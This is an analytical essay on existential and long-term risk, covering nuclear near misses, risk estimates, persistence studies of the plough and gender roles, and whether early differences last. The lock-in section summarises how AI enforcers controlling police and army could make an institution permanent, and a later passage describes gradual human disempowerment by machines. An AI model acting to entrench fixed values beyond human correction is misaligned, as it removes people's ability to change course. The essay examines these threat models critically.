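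The size of this selection effect depends on how many people the disaster would kill. If the risk of nuclear war since 1945 was 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one was about 92 per cent. If the risk was 3 per cent a year, the chance was about 8.5 per cent. The absence of war would therefore normally favour the lower risk by about eleven to one. Some philosophers argue that it would favour neither if any war would have killed everybody, because nobody could have survived to observe a war. Others reply that people are more likely to be alive if the risk was low.

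Most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors. If a war would have halved the number of people alive today, and you reason as though you were a random person from all the possible histories, the absence of war still favours the lower risk by about six to one. If a war would have left only one person in a hundred, the ratio falls to 1.1 to one. The anthropic shadow is therefore a serious problem for estimating extinction risk, but a smaller one for estimating the risk of a war like those most people feared in 1962.

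Survivors can at least count near misses, but the count is hard to interpret and incomplete. False alarms were common, and one that an officer catches may show that the system almost failed or that it worked. The Soviet navy kept the incident on B-59 secret for more than thirty years, and other crews may never have disclosed similar incidents.

People remember Petrov and Arkhipov because their stories are dramatic. Such cases can show that chance sometimes came close to deciding something important, but they provide very little evidence of how often it did. Estimating that would require examining a random sample of crises, including undramatic ones.

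The wording of a question about a crisis also affects how much chance people see in it. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically the two questions should have the same answer, but the experts saw considerably more room for chance when they considered the violent endings. Readers who have just learned about a captain shouting for his nuclear torpedo will probably overestimate the role of chance for the same reason.

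### Estimates of nuclear risk

A few researchers have used near misses to estimate yearly probabilities. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale war. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that its use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, or about 1.6 to 33 per cent over 81 years.

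Only the number of events comes from the historical record, and it is very small, at three. The last two figures are judgements about what would have happened next, and they account for the whole range. Kennedy's judgement was at the high end. He later put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the annual probability of a war between the United States and Russia that starts because one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They modelled how often serious false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response, and got a range of about 0.02 to 7 per cent. The highest figures are hard to believe, because at 7 per cent a year the chance of avoiding such a war for sixty years is only about 1 per cent.

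Collecting more near misses wouldn't narrow these ranges much, because the main disagreement is about how likely each one was to lead to war. If Soviet leaders would never have launched on a satellite warning alone, a hundred alarms like Petrov's would add almost nothing to the risk. But if Ketov's account of B-59 is accurate, a single case like that could add a good deal. Russian records of the submarine operation might help settle whether his account is right, but they are still secret.

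## Evidence and arguments on whether early differences last

An early invention, law or war can change the next hundred years and still make no difference after ten thousand. The technological completion conjecture covers all of history, so differences that fade within a few centuries hardly matter to it. Bostrom points out that any closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually settle into one of them or return to states it has been in before, but this doesn't establish whether all histories would settle into the same state.

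A small model shows what a permanent difference requires. Suppose a society is either free or despotic. Each year a free society has a chance a of becoming despotic, and a despotic one has a chance b of becoming free. After t years, starting out free raises the chance of being free by

(1 − a − b)ᵗ.

If a free society has a 0.2 per cent chance of losing its freedom each year, and an unfree one has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming free, a society that starts free is 74 percentage points more likely to be free after a century than one that starts unfree. After a thousand years the difference is 5 points. In the long run, the society is free a third of the time, however it started.

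If no society can ever escape despotism, the starting point also stops mattering, because every society eventually becomes despotic. History makes a permanent difference only if there are at least two conditions that societies can't leave, or that become so much harder to leave over time that some societies never do.

### Ploughs and women's work

The best-known evidence that differences can last for centuries comes from persistence studies, in which economists compare the distant past of places or peoples with their present. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had made men and women less equal. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children, so men did more of the farming. She argued that people then came to believe that women belonged at home, and kept believing it after they stopped farming.

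In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. They matched these groups to 7,612 modern languages and used maps of languages and population to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared countries with similar incomes, climates and early political development.

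In a country where everybody's ancestors used the plough, the share of women in the workforce in 2000 was about 12 percentage points lower than in one where nobody's did. The average across countries was 51 per cent. Women in countries with a history of plough use also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament. But plough use accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in women's employment between countries.

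Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues used the crops that each group's land could support. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than millet and sorghum do, and farmers can't control their climate. This method gave an even larger estimated effect on employment, about 22 points. But it assumes that crops affected women's work only through the plough. Women work more today where their ancestors' land suited millet and sorghum, yet such land didn't predict less ploughing. Crops therefore probably affected women's work in some other way too.

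Comparisons within countries gave mixed results. In one international survey, people in districts where more of the population had plough-using ancestors had less equal attitudes about gender, but women there were just as likely to work as women in other districts. Alesina and colleagues suspected that district was too imprecise a measure of ancestry, so they used census data on ethnic groups from eight countries. Women from plough-using groups were about 4 percentage points less likely to work than other women in the same district, though there was no clear difference in Mongolia or the Philippines.

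They found a similar gap of about 4 points among women born in the United States to immigrant parents. These women faced American laws and employers, so the difference probably came from something their families had passed on.

If the result is right, it is evidence against fixed use, because the old division of labour continued after the plough fell out of use, even though a tractor driver doesn't need a ploughman's strength. But norms can also change quickly. Among American women aged 35 to 44, the share in the workforce rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, a change about as large as even the higher estimate of the plough's effect.

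### Whether the pattern is only geography

Neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways, which makes coincidences look like evidence. Most of Europe used the plough and most of sub-Saharan Africa didn't, so anything else that differs between the two regions will also seem related to ploughing. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) raised this problem and examined 27 persistence studies. *Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020) reported that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the size of the effects by more than half.

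*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), a later version written with the econometrician Timothy Conley, illustrates the problem with 250 imaginary towns. Conley and Kelly gave each town two random values, with neighbouring towns getting similar ones. The two sets of values were independent of each other, so a standard test should have found a significant link about 5 per cent of the time, but it found one 38 per cent of the time. Neighbouring towns were so alike that all 250 gave about as much information about the average value as 12 unrelated towns would have.

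Conley and Kelly then retested 30 published studies, including the one on ploughs. When they replaced plough use with random values that had a similar geographical pattern, the original method gave a significant result about 30 per cent of the time.

They also recalculated the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if there were none. For the plough, it rose from below 0.001 to 0.045 when they allowed for broad regions and latitude, and to between 0.18 and 0.28 with their full correction. Only two of the 30 studies remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

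Conley and Kelly themselves say this doesn't show that the plough had no effect. One of their corrected tests divides the world into three large blocks of countries, which leaves so little independent information that only a very strong link could pass. They also retested one main result from each study. The census comparison avoids much of the problem because women in the same district share their surroundings. The result for immigrants' daughters is more exposed to it because their parents came from countries that also resemble neighbouring countries.

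The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth defends the field against the earlier criticisms in *Persistence* (2020). He accepts that researchers often misattribute effects or try different analyses until one looks significant, but he questions the statistical critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He wants more research on when it breaks down. In the published version, he adds that researchers should stop invoking culture out of habit and consider economic geography. A good harbour, for instance, can make the same town rich in every century, even if its residents pass nothing down from one generation to the next.

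Some differences probably do last for centuries, then, but researchers have measured few of them reliably.

### How an institution could keep its goals for millions of years

Past institutions changed largely because people died and their successors wanted something else. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this cause of change. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

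1. The founders record their values in great detail. They might even store emulations of their own brains, which later officials could consult about disputed cases.

2. The institution keeps many digital copies in different places and regularly compares them, so that it can repair any damaged copy.

3. AI systems that share these values do the institution's work. They don't age, and other systems can check them against the original and restore them if they change.

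4. These systems also control the police and the army, so no group inside the society can overthrow the institution.

5. No outside rival is strong enough to destroy it.

They conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution, it could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

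The copying step is the easiest to defend. Suppose that each year every copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage, and the institution then restores all copies to the majority version. With three copies, the majority will probably fail within about 2,300 years. With 21, the chance of failure over a billion years is about one in 30 million.

This assumes that the copies fail independently, as in the unilateralist's curse. If a software fault or an attack has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the record has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, however many copies there are.

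Preserving the words also doesn't preserve how people interpret them. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and ruled against it in public schools in 1954, although the constitutional amendment it was interpreting hadn't changed. An emulated founder might help, but would face questions nobody had considered, such as whether a copied mind can vote, and the answer might depend on how somebody asked.

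Loyal enforcement is harder still. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the institution would have to keep its yearly chance of losing control below about one in 1.4 million. Nobody knows whether engineers can build AI systems that reliable. The founders may also not want such an institution, because it couldn't change its goals to correct their mistakes.

### Why the usual causes of change might stop

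The philosopher William MacAskill made a broader case for lasting differences in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an August 2025 essay. He disputes the view that almost nothing people do now, apart from preventing extinction, will have a lasting effect. He thinks this view relies too much on a past in which rulers died, new generations had different values and new inventions upset old arrangements.

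Several of these causes could weaken at about the same time. Rulers might stop ageing, and people might choose their successors' values, particularly if those successors are digital minds. New inventions would also become rare near technological maturity.

The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. If different societies have settled them by then, none will be able to conquer or copy the others, and any differences between them could last as long as their institutions do.

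These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the past, but a difference can be permanent only if every cause of change becomes very weak. If three independent causes each had a 1 per cent chance per century of overturning a society's values, removing two of them would only triple the expected time until the next upheaval, from about 3,300 years to 10,000.

### Competition after invention has ended

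Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything people value. In one of his scenarios, minds that do nothing but work outcompete those that spend time on friendship, art and play. In another, firms assemble efficient workers from separate mental modules, and eventually no conscious being remains. If so, many different starting points would lead to the same result.

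He thought that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax or forbid the most ruthless ways of competing. Ending competition would then let human values survive, but it would also preserve the values of whoever controlled the singleton.

Competition might also be weaker than Bostrom feared. In a 2012 blog post, Shulman argued that a civilisation that wants to fill space with happy beings can spread almost as fast as one that only wants to spread. It can settle first, using the same efficient methods, and spend its resources on happiness later.

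Speed matters more when settlers want the same territory. If each group expands at a constant speed into its own region of space, the volume it controls is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a group that travels 1 per cent more slowly ends up with about 3 per cent less. If two groups start in the same place and race for the same stars, the faster one reaches every new star first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes such a race, in which competition favours colonists who use up resources to travel faster.

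### Reflection and bargaining

Societies might also converge by thinking carefully and reaching the same moral conclusions. Legal slavery was once common on every inhabited continent, and now every country bans it. But countries didn't ban it independently. Abolitionists read each other's arguments, and Britain used its navy and treaties to press other states to end the slave trade.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine how much agreement a good outcome would need. Enough people would have to reach the right moral view and act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this is likely. Two people can reason well from different starting points and still disagree, and someone who knows what is right may prefer something else.

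Reflection also takes time. If a small group seizes power and makes its values permanent before people have thought much about morality, it won't help that everyone would have agreed after another thousand years.

Bargaining could produce good outcomes even between groups that disagree about what is valuable. Suppose one group controls 90 per cent of all resources and wants to create as many happy people as possible, while another controls the rest and cares only about preserving nature on Earth. The first group can leave Earth alone and lose almost nothing, because most of its resources are elsewhere. If the second gives up most of its claims in space in exchange, both get nearly everything they want.

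If both groups want as much of the same resource as they can get, no such deal exists. A peaceful agreement would probably leave them with about 90 and 10 per cent, so the early events that gave the first group its advantage would still affect the outcome permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that someone might prepare to do things others find horrible just to win concessions for stopping. A few such threats could destroy much of the gain from bargaining.

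### Whether people will ever steer

In his essay *The Choice Transition*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a change from a world whose overall course nobody chooses to one that somebody deliberately steers. Competition and accident may determine events before such a change, and the values of whoever is then in charge may determine them afterwards. Chance could therefore have a permanent effect by influencing who takes charge.

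In a 2025 online discussion of the Mechanize founders' essay, one critic cited Cotton-Barratt and argued that civilisation is already becoming more intentional. The objection that better coordination may come too late also applies to this argument. Neither side offered a way to measure how intentional a civilisation is.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe the opposite possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that if machines replace human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, people could slowly lose influence without anyone seizing power.

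A participant in the same discussion thought soldiers mattered most, because rulers began to treat ordinary people well when guns made mass armies effective, and will stop when automated weapons make such armies useless. The reply was that modern armies are already small enough for a government to use against its own people, and that culture and economic interests help restrain governments. If the first view is right, democracy could last for two centuries and then disappear in many countries at once.

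### What each forecast takes for granted

| Forecast | What it needs | What history partly tests | What has no historical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution preserves its founders' goals | Exact copies, loyal AI enforcement and no strong rival | Copying information accurately | AI systems that keep their goals for centuries; a world power without rivals |
| Competition makes societies alike | Contact, lasting rivalry and one clearly best way to live | States copying their rivals | Competition after invention has ended |
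| Reflection makes societies agree | The same conclusions from different starting points, and the power to act on them | Moral change among societies in contact | Agreement between societies that never met |
| Bargaining satisfies most values | Enforceable deals, compatible aims and few threats | Treaties between states | Deals that must hold forever |

Nobody has observed a civilisation that has finished inventing, so every forecast in the table extends evidence from growing societies to one that has stopped growing. Each forecast could also be right about a different period. For example, over the next thousand years competition might decide which societies survive, and the last survivor might then preserve its goals.

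### Who would get a treatment for ageing

Most lists of what a mature civilisation could do include control of ageing. If every society had a cheap treatment that let people live about a thousand years, and births continued at today's rate of about 130 million a year, the population would eventually reach about 130 billion. Keeping it near 8 billion would require limiting births to about 8 million a year, so a society that treated everybody would need to limit births, find more room or accept crowding. Who gets the treatment would depend on whether societies still compete and on whether their founders' values last.

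If rivalry has ended and the founders' values persist, the treatment's use depends on those values. A world government whose founders thought long life was a right would treat everyone. Founders who wanted to reward loyalty might reserve the treatment for officials, and founders who thought death gave life its meaning might forbid it. The treatment would be equally cheap in all three worlds, and each policy could last for millions of years.

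If rivalry has ended but values drift, no policy is permanent. With a 10 per cent chance each century of switching between universal treatment and a ban, the original policy would make almost no difference after 5,000 years. But people who live for a thousand years may keep their opinions for that long, which would make universal treatment harder to abandon than a ban. If the chance of abandoning universal treatment were only 1 per cent per century, and the chance of ending a ban stayed at 10 per cent, the world would in the long run have universal treatment about 91 per cent of the time, whichever policy it began with.

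When rivals and their differing values persist, several policies can coexist as long as none puts its followers at too great a disadvantage. For example, someone who trains until 25, retires at 65 and dies at 80 works for half their life, while someone who trained until 25 and then worked until dying at 1,000 would work for more than 97 per cent of theirs. Giving everyone life-extending treatment might therefore nearly double output per person. A small religious community protected by a friendly state could refuse the treatment and forgo the extra output, but a great power with hostile neighbours probably couldn't.

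If rivalry continues and values drift, governments will tend to adopt whatever makes them stronger. They might make life-extending treatment compulsory for pilots and scientists, who take a long time to train. But if machines already do all the valuable work, longer human lives give the state no military or economic advantage, and it may treat only those who can pay. The effect of competition on how the treatment is used therefore depends on whether automation arrived first.

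The treatment could also affect how long values last, because old age would no longer remove rulers. Suppose an autocrat takes the treatment at 60 and has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing power or being killed. He would have about a 5 per cent chance of still ruling after a century, so the treatment alone wouldn't make his rule permanent. But if AI systems that could enforce his wishes indefinitely arrived fifty years after the treatment, he would have about a 22 per cent chance of still ruling and being able to use them. If they arrived before the treatment but after he had died of old age, somebody else would decide what they enforced.
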